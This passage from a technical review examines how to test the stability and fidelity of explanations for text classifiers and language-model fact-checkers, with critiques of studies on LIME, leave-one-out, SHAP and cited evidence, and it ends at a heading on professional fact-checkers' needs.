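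*Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a network called ExpNet to predict from BERT's attention weights which words people marked as important, so its target is plausibility rather than fidelity.

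## Measuring stability under small changes to the text, and finding the cause of instability

Small edits to a text can change attention heatmaps and other kinds of explanation. A fact-checker might correct a typo in a claim, run the classifier again and get the same verdict with different words highlighted. A stability test measures how often this happens. The change may come from the explanation method, the classifier or the way the evaluator compared the two sets of scores, and a good test distinguishes between these causes.

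### The procedure

1. Run the explanation method several times on the unchanged text. Any differences between the runs are the method's own noise.
2. Edit the text in a way that keeps its meaning, for example with a typo, a synonym or a paraphrase, and have a person read a sample of the results.
3. Run the classifier on the edited text. Keep the case only if the predicted category is the same, and report how many cases this excludes.
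4. Match the words of the two versions, so that a replacement corresponds to the word it replaced, and a word that has moved still counts as the same word.
5. Compare the two explanations, and set the result against the noise from the first step.
6. Repeat this for many texts and give an interval. Several edited versions of one text are not independent, so any resampling should draw whole texts, each with all its versions.

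The second step needs a human reader because software that replaces words doesn't always preserve meaning. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) shows a news item in which the software replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton". Deleting words is even riskier. Losing a "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and an explanation that changes as a result may be correct.

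### Two versions of one headline

Suppose a classifier labels the headline "Doctors hide shocking cure that drug companies have secretly known for decades" as false, and does so again after an editor changes "companies" to "firms". The explanations rank these words highest:

| Rank | Original headline | Edited headline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | shocking | hide |
| 2 | hide | shocking |
| 3 | secretly | firms |
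| 4 | cure | Doctors |
| 5 | companies | decades |

The top word has changed, so the case counts as a flip. The flip rate is the share of cases in which this happens. Top-five overlap divides the number of words on both lists by the number of different words on either list. Counting "firms" as "companies", the lists share three words and contain seven between them:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

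The overlap would be 2/8, or 0.25, if "firms" were not matched with "companies". Some papers divide the number of shared words by five instead, which gives 0.60 for the same two lists when those words are matched, so an overlap figure is hard to interpret without its formula.

Short texts also produce overlap by chance. Two random choices of five words from this twelve-word headline would share at least three words 31% of the time. For a 300-word article with no repeated words, the chance is about one in 45,000.

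Rank correlation again gives too much weight to unimportant words, and it has no natural way to handle words that appear in only one version. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, prefer rank-biased overlap, which avoids both problems:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d \ge 1} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

$A_d$ is the share of words the two lists have in common down to rank $d$, and a smaller $p$ puts more weight on the top ranks. When $p = 0.5$ and the measure is rescaled to stop at rank five, the two lists above score 0.40. If "shocking" and "hide" had kept their order, the score would be 0.91, but the top-five overlap would still be 0.43.

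### Noise in the explanation method

LIME deletes words at random, so its scores vary from run to run. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from tabular breast cancer data, selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. Burger and colleagues measured the same noise on text, using three classifiers and three datasets. Between 76% and 93% of LIME's top words stayed among its top words when it was rerun on the same text.

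This noise can account for most of the instability that edits appear to cause. On IMDb film reviews, 82% to 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five after a rerun on unedited text, and 78% to 84% did after random replacement of up to a tenth of the words. An evaluator who measured only the second figure would attribute existing instability to the edits. The edits had a larger effect on sentences averaging eleven tokens, where 87% to 93% of the top two words stayed in the top two after a rerun, but only 72% to 79% did after random replacements. Those edits were proportionally larger, however, because Burger and colleagues allowed up to three replacements even in the shortest texts.

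Using more altered copies of a text reduces the noise in LIME's explanations, and longer texts need more copies. On the IMDb reviews, which averaged 230 tokens, when LIME used fewer than about 4,000 copies, small changes in that number led to very different explanations. Siwek and colleagues used about 1,000 for much longer fake-news articles, so some of the words they highlighted may have been selected more by chance than for their effect on the classifier.

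Too few samples can also exaggerate the effect of edits. In 2021 Sinha and colleagues reported that LIME was unstable when words changed, but they sampled only 500 altered copies and allowed edits to the most important words. Burger and colleagues argue that both choices make LIME look less stable than it is, and *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) repeats this criticism.

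Leave-one-out involves no sampling, so its noise is zero as long as the classifier always returns the same probabilities for the same text. This is worth checking if the classifier runs on another company's servers.

### Six models and 64,800 cases

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (April 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at the business software company Workday compared the stability of leave-one-out explanations across six models. Two were small models that output a category directly, BERT and its close relative RoBERTa. The other four were much larger language models that generate text, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The researchers prompted these four for the category and used the probabilities of the possible answers as the classifier's output.

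They took 200 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2, which contains film-review sentences, AG News and IMDb. Each text went through six kinds of edit:

- swapping neighbouring characters
- deleting characters
- replacing words with synonyms
- deleting words
- shuffling nearby words
- translating the text into German and back

Each edit had three strengths, nominally affecting 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters or words. That makes 18 versions per text, 3,600 cases for each model and dataset, and 64,800 in total.

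| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate when the category held | Top-five overlap | Category held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 | 100.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 | 96.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 | 96.8% |
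| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 | 98.5% |

The flip rate averaged 0.47 for the two BERT-type models and 0.125 for the four larger ones, which is 73% lower. BERT's flip rate was highest on the longest texts, at 0.59 on IMDb compared with 0.41 on SST-2. The largest Llama model had its lowest rate, 0.03, on AG News.

The gap depended heavily on the kind of edit. Deleting words changed the top word in 83% of cases for the BERT-type models and 20% for the larger ones. Shuffling changed it in 69% and 22%. Synonyms and back-translation, the edits that best preserve meaning, changed it in only about 3% of cases for the BERT-type models and 2% for the larger ones. If all six kinds of edit carry equal weight, these averages imply a rate for typos of about 60% with the BERT-type models and 14% with the larger ones. The larger models' advantage therefore comes almost entirely from typos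 and from edits that damage the sentence.

Zhang and colleagues recommend large models where explanations must satisfy auditors. They report that auditors of systems for personnel and financial screening objected when correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a warning. But by their estimate, a leave-one-out explanation takes about 64 times as much computation with a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters as with BERT, and 636 times as much with the 70-billion-parameter model.

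### Could the measurement have produced the gap?

The larger models differ from BERT and RoBERTa in architecture and training as well as size, which Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge. Within each family, the bigger version had the lower flip rate, which suggests size matters. But the comparison includes no small text-generating models and no large BERT-type ones, so it cannot show how much of the main gap is due to size.

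It is also unclear whether BERT and RoBERTa were working classifiers. The paper reports neither their accuracy nor any training on the three tasks. RoBERTa's predicted category stayed the same in 100.0% of cases on every dataset, which means at most one change in 3,600 cases, even though some edits deleted a fifth of the words. A model with an untrained final layer often gives nearly the same probabilities for every text. Its predicted category would almost never change, and its leave-one-out scores would be so small that any edit could reorder them. Zhang and colleagues call stable predictions with unstable explanations an "Inconsistency Paradox", but an untrained final layer would produce the same pattern.

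Another problem is in the formula for the flip rate. The text describes a change in the most important word, but the formula compares word positions:

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{top}_1(x_i) \ne \text{top}_1(\tilde x_i)\bigr], \qquad \text{top}_1(x) = \arg\max_{j}\,\text{Imp}(w_j; x)$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the edited text, $\text{Imp}$ is the leave-one-out score and $j$ is a position. If "shocking" is the top word at position 3 and an edit deletes the first word, "shocking" moves to position 2. The formula counts a flip, although the same word is still on top. Suppose an edit deletes $k$ of $n$ words at random, and the top word is equally likely to be anywhere. The top word survives in its original position with probability

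$$\frac{n-k}{n(k+1)}$$

If the code follows the formula, a perfectly stable explanation would appear to flip in 69% of cases for a 20-word text and 96% for a 240-word text, averaged over the three strengths of deletion. For texts of 20, 40 and 240 words, roughly the lengths in the three datasets, the average is 82%. The measured rate for BERT and RoBERTa was 83%, so in that case the result may contain almost no information about their explanations.

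Ties could prevent this effect in the larger models. Suppose a model's logit is 12 and deleting an important word lowers it to 10. The probability falls from 0.999994 to 0.999955. If the software reports four decimals, both values round to 1.0000, so the word gets a score of zero, as does every less important word. Zhang and colleagues broke ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost word. If every score is tied, choosing the leftmost word gives position 1 before and after any edit, and the explanation looks perfectly stable. Their control for overconfident models, which keeps only cases with an unchanged category, doesn't address this, because a model with probabilities this close to 1 rarely changes its category.

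These two effects would produce much of the pattern, including the high rates for BERT and RoBERTa on long texts, but they don't easily explain the back-translation results. Translating a review into German and back usually shifts the positions of its words, so comparing positions should produce many flips, yet the rate was about 3%. The code may have matched words instead of positions, or the translation may have left most texts nearly unchanged. The paper doesn't report how many words the synonyms or translations changed, so even the low rates are hard to interpret.

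In tests on 180 SST-2 cases with BERT, LIME had a flip rate of 0.74 and leave-one-out 0.59. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT is the source of the instability, but the tests do not settle the question, because LIME adds sampling noise and the comparison included none of the larger models. The reported 95% interval for BERT on IMDb, 0.574 to 0.607, is about as narrow as it would be for 3,600 unrelated texts. The data are 18 versions of each of 200 texts, so the uncertainty could be as large as ±0.07. That could account for some of the differences among the larger models, but not for the gap between 0.47 and 0.125.

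The finding that larger language models have more stable explanations is plausible but unproven. A convincing repeat of the experiment would first confirm each classifier's accuracy, then match words instead of positions, compute scores from log-odds and report how many texts had ties.

### Comparing a text with its own paraphrase

Another paper from April 2026, Sakib, Wang and colleagues' *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, reports that synonyms do make explanations less stable. They computed SHAP scores for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on SST-2 and IMDb. To paraphrase the texts, they gave each word a 20% chance of being replaced with a synonym from the WordNet database. Their Explanation Stability Score is the average cosine similarity between lists of SHAP scores. It is 1 when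 two lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.

For BERT on the SST-2 test texts, the score was 0.110 for the originals and 0.095 for the paraphrases. Across both datasets, paraphrasing lowered the score by 10% to 14% for BERT and by 9% to 10% for RoBERTa. The paper concludes that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust, but DistilBERT's score started much lower and fell by 13% to 23%.

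The algorithm computes the score by comparing the explanations of different texts with the same label, first among the originals and then among the paraphrases. It does not compare a text's explanation with that of its own paraphrase. Two positive reviews may praise different things in different words, so a similarity of 0.11 between their explanations is unsurprising and not a sign of instability.

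This measure can miss instability. Suppose two reviews, each two words long, both have SHAP scores of (1, 0) before paraphrasing and (0, 1) afterwards. Each explanation has moved entirely to the other word, but the similarity between the two explanations is 1 both times, which would count as perfect stability. The 10% to 14% fall shows that explanations of different reviews became slightly less alike, but not how much any single explanation changed.

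Sampling noise may also contribute to the measured instability. Sakib and colleagues limited SHAP to 100 evaluations per text, for texts of up to 512 tokens, and acknowledge that their score includes noise from the explanation method. Repeating SHAP on the unchanged texts and comparing each text with its own paraphrase would fix both problems.

### What has changed when an explanation changes

In a 2022 paper, Ivankay and colleagues tested six kinds of classifier on five datasets, including one of fake news. They found that replacing a small share of the words could sharply lower the correlation between the explanations before and after, even when the prediction stayed the same. In the "Rumsfeld" example, the correlation was −0.07, although the probability of the correct category fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. These results describe the worst edits that a search could find, not the typical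 effect of a typo or a rewording. They also conclude that the explanations lack fidelity, but this follows only if the classifier was still relying on the same words.

Apart from sampling noise, an explanation might change for two main reasons. One is a sharp bend in the function that the classifier computes. The earlier example function climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Moving the input from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the output by only 0.01, but the gradient drops from 1 to 0. The integrated gradients attribution barely changes, from 0.99 to 1. If plain gradients change sharply after an edit while integrated gradients and leave-one-out scores barely change, a bend is the likely cause.

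Training a smoother network may help. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers with a limited slope, so that the output cannot change faster than the input. These networks gave more consistent explanations when trained on different parts of the data. But limiting the slope doesn't remove bends. The gradient of the function above still jumps, even though its slope never exceeds 1.

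The other reason is that the classifier itself uses different words after the edit. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, demonstrated this with a two-part classifier of the kind described earlier, whose first part passes only about 20% of the words to the second. If the selection changes, the classifier is certainly using different words, so the instability cannot come from an explanation method.

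They replaced up to 10% of the words in SST-2 sentences, keeping the predicted category the same and counting synonyms as the same word. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version for which the model selected entirely different words. This rose to 50.5% when they replaced up to 20% of the words. They too searched for the worst case, and a model that makes all-or-nothing selections may be less stable than an ordinary classifier. Still, the experiment shows that an unchanged category is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. Even a model that guessed at random between two categories would predict the same one again half the time.

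Ju and colleagues suggest training the classifier to withstand small edits before testing its explanations, and excluding low-confidence predictions. Excluding these leaves a higher proportion of very confident predictions, where rounded probabilities produce ties, so evaluators who do this should compute the scores from logits.

Deleting the top-ranked words from both the original and edited texts can help to identify the cause of instability. Suppose deleting the new top five words from the edited text lowers the probability by 0.40, while deleting the old top five lowers it by 0.10, and the figures are reversed for the original text. The classifier probably relies on different words after the edit, and the explanation correctly reflects that change. If the old words still matter more in the edited text, the explanation method is probably at fault. If both sets matter equally, they may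 carry the same information, which makes their order almost arbitrary. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives "very" and "good" as an example of neighbouring words that overlap in this way. In its preliminary test of attention scores, 14.5% of neighbouring pairs had an unstable order when DistilBERT was trained five times.

### Is the model or the method to blame?

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tested whether instability comes from the classifier or the explanation method. They applied LIME and two approximations of Shapley values to three kinds of classifier on four datasets. In one condition, they added random noise to the word embeddings, so that the disturbance passed through the classifier. In the other, they left the text unchanged and added noise to the output probabilities, which should affect only the explanation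 method. Only the noise in the embeddings changed the word rankings, so they concluded that the classifier was probably the main source of instability.

The second result looks too clean. At the strongest setting, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the entire range of a probability. If each of LIME's altered copies had received its own noise of that size, the scores would have been close to random. It seems more likely that every copy of a text received the same noise, or that the noise never reached the explanation method. With $\varepsilon_k$ for the noise added to category $k$, the rescaled probability is

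$$\tilde P_k = \frac{P_k + \varepsilon_k}{1 + \sum_i \varepsilon_i}$$

If the noise is the same for every copy, this expression is a linear function of $P_k$. As long as the denominator is positive, the noise multiplies every word's score by the same positive number, so the ranking cannot change. This test therefore cannot distinguish an unstable method from a stable one.

Their other evidence covers only short texts. In a simulation with 200 altered copies, LIME's calculation was numerically stable for texts of 20 to 40 words. The IMDb reviews in Tang and colleagues' experiment averaged 268 words, and 200 copies cannot determine that many separate scores without further constraints. Burger and colleagues' reruns also show that LIME can be unstable when neither the text nor the classifier has changed. Ju and colleagues' experiment shows that classifiers cause some of the instability, but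 it does not rule out the explanation methods as another cause.

### Preferences built into the explanation method

Some methods tend to highlight certain words or positions even when nothing in the text predicts the label. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested six methods on classifiers trained on 20-token texts with random labels. One set of texts consisted entirely of full stops and commas. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times each on these texts, and the classifiers performed at chance level, as intended. A method with no positional bias should therefore rank each of the twenty positions first about equally often.

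Kamp and colleagues measured the distance from that even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. On the full stops and commas, plain gradients scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where they strongly favoured the start of the text. LIME scored 0.23 and 0.07, and integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. With ModernBERT, integrated gradients also favoured full stops over commas. Kamp and colleagues checked sufficiency and comprehensiveness on another of the artificial datasets. Both were close to zero for all six methods, so these removal tests did not reveal the biases.

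A classifier trained on random labels may still respond slightly to the first token, and a method that highlights that token would then be correct. Differences between methods on the same classifier are better evidence that a method is biased toward certain tokens, although gradients and LIME can also differ because they measure different things.

A second experiment used classifiers that had learned their task almost perfectly. Each text contained either three sentences that expressed a cause or three that did not, and the dataset included all six orders of every set of three. If one sentence gives the strongest signal, its words should rank highest wherever it appears, so across the six orders the top-ranked words should be in each position a third of the time. Explanations of BERT slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causes. For ModernBERT on texts with causes,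 the distance from an even spread was 0.11 for a version of SHAP and 0.01 for LIME.

An explanation method's preference for certain word positions distorts stability tests. A method that favours the first position looks stable when an edit replaces words in place. When an edit deletes the first word, it looks unstable if the evaluator compares words, but stable if the evaluator compares positions. An easy way to detect the problem is to record the position of the top-ranked word in every text in the sample.

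### Stable explanations that explain nothing

If the edits don't move or remove any words, the flip rate is zero both for an explanation that always highlights the first word and for a faithful explanation of a classifier whose reasons stay the same. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can be "stable yet stably misleading". A high stability score means little unless the method also gives a different explanation when the classifier's reasons change.

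For example, with the earlier classifier that detects only a news agency's name, adding the name to a headline should change a faithful explanation from highlighting nothing to highlighting the name. An explanation that only highlights words from a fixed list of sensational words would stay the same.

Fel and colleagues build a measure on this idea by comparing networks trained on different parts of an image dataset. When one network classifies an image correctly and another gets it wrong, their explanations should differ more than when both are right. The measure is how well a single threshold on the distance between explanations separates these two cases.

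A stability test for text classifiers can also include edits that change the verdict. For example, a method might have an average top-five overlap of 0.80 after edits that leave the verdict alone and 0.30 after edits that change it. A method that always highlights the same positions would score 1.00 in both cases, showing that its explanations don't respond to changes in the verdict. The importance scores must be computed for the same category before and after each edit. Otherwise, a changed verdict in a two-category classifier reverses the sign of every score, and the explanation seems to change even if the same words matter just as much.

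*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) uses stability as one requirement among several. Its system, tested on tabular data, withholds a prediction when it estimates that the explanation will be poor. In the paper's simulated tests, an explanation counts as good only if it is faithful, stable and plausible, and the least stable 10% fail automatically. This rule rejects faithful explanations of an unstable classifier along with bad explanations of a stable one. That makes sense for protecting users, who may not notice the instability themselves. It would be unfair for ranking explanation methods, because the most faithful method would score lower whenever the basis for the classifier's predictions changed.

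## Testing explanations that cite evidence or are written in prose

In many current fact-checking systems, a retriever finds documents about a claim, a verifier compares the claim with them and returns a verdict such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and a language model writes a justification. Deletion tests can be applied to the documents, because the verifier takes them as input, but not directly to the justification, which is usually an output.

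### Removing one passage at a time

Leave-one-out can also be applied to retrieved passages instead of words. The evaluator keeps the claim fixed, removes one passage at a time and records how far the log-odds of the original verdict fall. With five passages, this takes six runs. Running all 32 combinations is also feasible, so an evaluator can calculate SHAP's averages exactly instead of sampling. The remaining passages are still normal text, which weakens the objection that deletion tests use texts with missing words.

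Redundancy is a bigger problem, because news sites reprint the same agency reports. Suppose the log-odds of "refuted" are 3.0 when the evidence is a ministry statement and two copies of an agency report. Removing either copy leaves the log-odds unchanged, while removing the statement lowers them to 2.2, so the statement ranks as the most important evidence. But removing both copies lowers them to −0.5. Tests should therefore remove near-duplicates together as well as one at a time.

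Running the verifier once more, on the claim alone, shows how much the evidence affects its output. If the log-odds are 3.0 with the passages and 2.8 without them, the verifier barely used the passages, however relevant they look.

### Five verifiers and their own explanations

Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, applied LIME and SHAP to evidence, treating each sentence, table cell or question-and-answer pair as one feature. They mixed relevant evidence with irrelevant material in four datasets, one of them in two versions, and tested whether the explanations distinguished relevant from irrelevant items.

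Of the five verifiers, RoBERTa had no explainer of its own, while GFCE learns to give verdicts and select evidence together. The other three were language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), which the researchers prompted to list the useful evidence. LIME and SHAP used 500 altered evidence sets per claim for RoBERTa and GFCE, and 100 for Llama. The researchers did not run them on GPT or Claude because making hundreds of paid calls per claim was impractical. To label each piece of evidence as useful or noise, they added up the absolute values of its contributions and applied a cut-off chosen on 100 training claims.

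SHAP was more accurate than LIME in 62% of comparisons. On GFCE, post hoc scores beat the system's own explainer in 13 of 15 comparisons (three measures on five dataset versions). Bussotti and colleagues suggest that GFCE's weakness may lie more in its explainer than in its verifier. The cut-off may explain some of the gap, because it was used to tune the post hoc scores for two of the three measures. Claude's own selections were the most accurate on four of the five dataset versions.

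These results measure agreement with people about which evidence is relevant, not fidelity. Claude could list the right passages after deciding from memory, and Bussotti and colleagues warn that its selections don't establish what determined the verdict. The success at detecting noise also needs to be compared with a baseline. On FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia content, only about 7% of the retrieved evidence was relevant. If the same proportion of the scored pieces was relevant, labelling every piece as noise would be about 93% accurate.

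The intercept, the part of the verdict's score that LIME or SHAP doesn't attribute to any evidence, is more informative about fidelity. On the real-world claims in AVeriTeC, the intercept dominated all of RoBERTa's verdicts, and GFCE behaved similarly. On the two-verdict version of FEVEROUS, evidence accounted for most of RoBERTa's "refuted" verdicts. For "supported", only the intercept was clearly different from zero, so the model may return that verdict whenever it detects no refuting evidence. Listing supporting passages under such a verdict would mislead a fact-checker. However, the intercept includes any general bias toward one verdict as well as the effect of the claim.

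### Contexts that contradict the model's memory

Researchers can identify which passage a model used by planting a false answer in it. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025), Sun, Atanasova and colleagues ask a model a question without any documents and note its answer. They then supply a passage containing a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the passage must be the source.

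One test question is where Newport County football club has its headquarters. The model learned "Newport" in training, but one passage it is given says Ankara and another says Calgary. If the model answers "Calgary", a good explanation should highlight the Calgary passage, especially the word "Calgary". The answer "Newport" is harder to trace, because it could come from training or from the Ankara passage, which also describes the club as based in Newport.

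The framework has four set-ups: one contradicting passage, one irrelevant passage, two contradicting passages, and one contradicting passage with one irrelevant passage. Sun and colleagues tested four explanation methods on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The first three methods were leave-one-out, integrated gradients and the weights of one attention head in the last layer. The fourth, their own MechLight, finds the attention head that most raises the logit of the model's answer relative to that of the competing answer, and displays that head's attention weights.

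Each method is scored on how well it finds the answer word by averaging the reciprocal of the rank it gives that word. Ranking the word first in one text and tenth in another gives (1 + 0.1)/2, or 0.55. With one contradicting passage, the median score was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for leave-one-out. Last-layer attention averaged 0.147. Yet attention had the best comprehensiveness of the four methods in this set-up on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the five models, on both datasets for which the paper gives removal scores. A good removal score therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will find the source of an answer.

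They also measured how far the top five importance scores reduce uncertainty about whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. With one contradicting passage, the typical reduction was 19.8% for leave-one-out, 16.5% for MechLight and about 9% for the other two. These percentages are hard to interpret without results for random scores. The published formula measures how mixed the sources are among the five most similar cases. Five random cases often come mostly from one source by chance, so meaningless scores would appear to reduce uncertainty by about 17% if both sources were equally common. The 9% figures are lower than that, so the code may have used different settings. A second measure, based on a classifier trained to predict the source, showed similar trends.

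MechLight also has an advantage in this test because it selects a different head depending on whether the model gave the passage's answer or the remembered one, so the choice of head already identifies the answer's source.

All the methods did worse on long contexts. There, leave-one-out and integrated gradients tended to favour the later of two passages, while the attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. The pattern persisted when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages. Anyone scoring retrieved evidence should therefore repeat the test with the passages in a different order.

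Only part of the framework applies to verdicts, because the word "refuted" need not appear in any passage. An evaluator could instead add an invented report about an invented event to the evidence, confirm that it changes the verdict, and check whether the explanation cites it as a reason for the verdict.

### Fidelity to the model and support by the evidence

A written justification raises two separate questions: whether the stated reasons produced the model's verdict (fidelity to the model), and whether the cited documents back up the justification's claims (support by the evidence). Researchers use "faithfulness" for both, so a paper's definition of the term is a better guide to what it tested than its title.

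Suppose a system checks the claim that Bonn is the capital of Germany. It returns "false" and writes that the capital is Berlin, citing an encyclopedia page that fully supports this justification. But when an evaluator changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" on the page, the system returns the same verdict and justification. The justification lacks fidelity because the model answered from memory and attached a citation that happened to match.

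The example adapts one from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), who call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They copied a short phrase from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, then ran the model again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage for it 57% of the time.

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan's *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeated the test with a different model and counted every case, whether or not the phrase reappeared. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three Wikipedia-based datasets and 3% on a web-based one. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger as its source for who played the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of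 a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better overall.

Khan and Bhuyan also show why the test needs a control without the planted phrase. When they planted phrases in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, the new answer cited those passages at least once in 79% to 90% of cases. These rates do not by themselves show widespread post-rationalisation, because the figure without the planted phrase was 100%, as they had selected passages the model already cited.

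If the citation moves to a different passage, the model was matching words. Even if the citation stays the same, the model may not have used the cited passage. Testing whether it did requires removing or altering the passage, as in the Bonn example.

*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles after receiving the correct verdict. The reasons in these articles can't have produced the verdict, so the only remaining test is whether the evidence supports what the articles say. Supplying the verdict made the citations more accurate, but it didn't make the evidence more likely to imply what the article stated.

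### Changing the stated reasons

Written explanations don't give each input word an importance score, so evaluators have no scores to correlate with falls in the logit. A reason such as "these figures are out of date" may not correspond to any particular word in the input. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that evaluators also can't delete a written explanation from the input as they can highlighted words. Instead, they change the input in other ways and check whether the verdict and the justification respond as they should.

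Suppose a system rejects the claim that a bridge cost 40 million euros, and its explanation is that an audit puts the cost at 25 million. Changing the audit's figure to 40 million should reverse the verdict. If it doesn't, the stated reason was not decisive. The evaluator should also change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the speaker's party. If that reverses the verdict, the explanation is incomplete.

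*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) tests automatically for omitted reasons by inserting words that change the prediction, then checking whether the new explanation mentions any of them. In one example, inserting "blue" changed the model's judgement about two sentences from "neutral" to "contradiction", but the explanation didn't mention the colour. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a simple version that makes 20 random insertions per text, each an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the prediction changes and the explanation doesn't include the inserted word. This check wrongly fails an explanation that uses a synonym, and passes one that merely repeats the whole input.

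*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes another test, similar to a sufficiency test, that builds a new input from the stated reasons and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

If the model writes its reasons before the verdict, an evaluator can edit the reasons. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule derives the decision from a list of intermediate results, such as a checklist. For example, a claim might count as supported only if the date, place and amount all match the evidence. Changing "amount matches" to "amount doesn't match" should then change a "supported" verdict, and the rule determines the correct verdict after every edit.

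Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tested LLaDA-8B on 500 AVeriTeC claims. The model can fill in text in any order, so Devasier could fix either the verdict or the justification and have the model write the other. Given a wrong verdict, the model rationalised it in 56% of cases and contradicted it in 44%, as judged by another language model. Devasier then gave the model these justifications and had it predict the verdict. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when people had written the justifications.

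The experiment shows that a justification already in place can change this model's verdict. It does not show that the justification usually produces the verdict, because in normal use the model settled on a verdict within the first few steps, before completing the justification, even when the prompt asked for the justification first.

Sun reports a more general objection, that many of these tests measure only self-consistency, because a model's verdict and justification can change together even if different computations produce them. Sun also found that training models to improve on one fidelity measure for step-by-step reasoning did not consistently improve the others. Evaluators should therefore report which change they tested and how often the response was correct, instead of a general "faithfulness" score.

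### Automatic scores of support by the evidence

Checking every cited document by hand is slow, so researchers use automatic scores. Marinov (2025), in *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested four of them on 350 PolitiFact claims. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a verdict and justification for each claim from the supplied evidence. The scores work as follows:

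- FactCC classifies each sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the evidence.
- G-Eval asks a language model for a rating from 1 to 5.
- QAGs turns each sentence into a question, finds an answer in the evidence and compares the answer with the sentence.
- UniEval uses a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality.

Marinov first compared the scores with how closely each justification resembled the journalist's. The highest rank correlation was 0.23, for FactCC, and UniEval's was slightly negative. These low correlations are weak evidence against the scores, because a justification can be fully supported without resembling what a journalist wrote. The scores also hardly agreed with one another, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.09, which is more worrying.

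Marinov's other test gives clearer evidence. It adds up to three sentences that are either unrelated to the claim, or on topic but without support in the evidence. A useful score should fall in both cases. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Score | Original justification | Three unrelated sentences added | Three unsupported sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
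| G-Eval | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| QAGs | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| UniEval | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

FactCC and UniEval detected the irrelevant sentences, but their scores rose slightly when the added sentences were on topic and unsupported. These errors are more dangerous in a fact-check because readers are less likely to notice them.

Marinov's implementation may explain some of the failures. It splits long evidence into chunks, and FactCC accepts a sentence that seems consistent with any one chunk. If there were ten chunks and each had an independent 20% chance of leading FactCC to accept an unsupported sentence, about 89% of unsupported sentences would pass. QAGs compares a whole sentence with a short extracted answer, which could keep its scores low whatever the evidence contains. G-Eval ran on the same small model that wrote the justifications, and a stronger judge might do better. Evaluators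 can test a newer score the same way, by adding on-topic but unsupported sentences to a sample of their own justifications and seeing whether the score falls.

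## What professional fact-checkers ask of an explanation

An evaluator can test fidelity and stability without fact-checkers, but testing usefulness requires people with a decision to make. The choice of decision matters because an explanation that helps an editor pick a claim to check may not help in judging whether the claim is true.

In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents about what they need from automated tools. The interviews, each about an hour long, took place in June and July 2024. Each interviewee described how they had checked a recent claim, which tools they used and what they would want those tools to explain. Like earlier researchers, Warren and colleagues divide fact-checking into four stages.

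### From a claim to a published verdict

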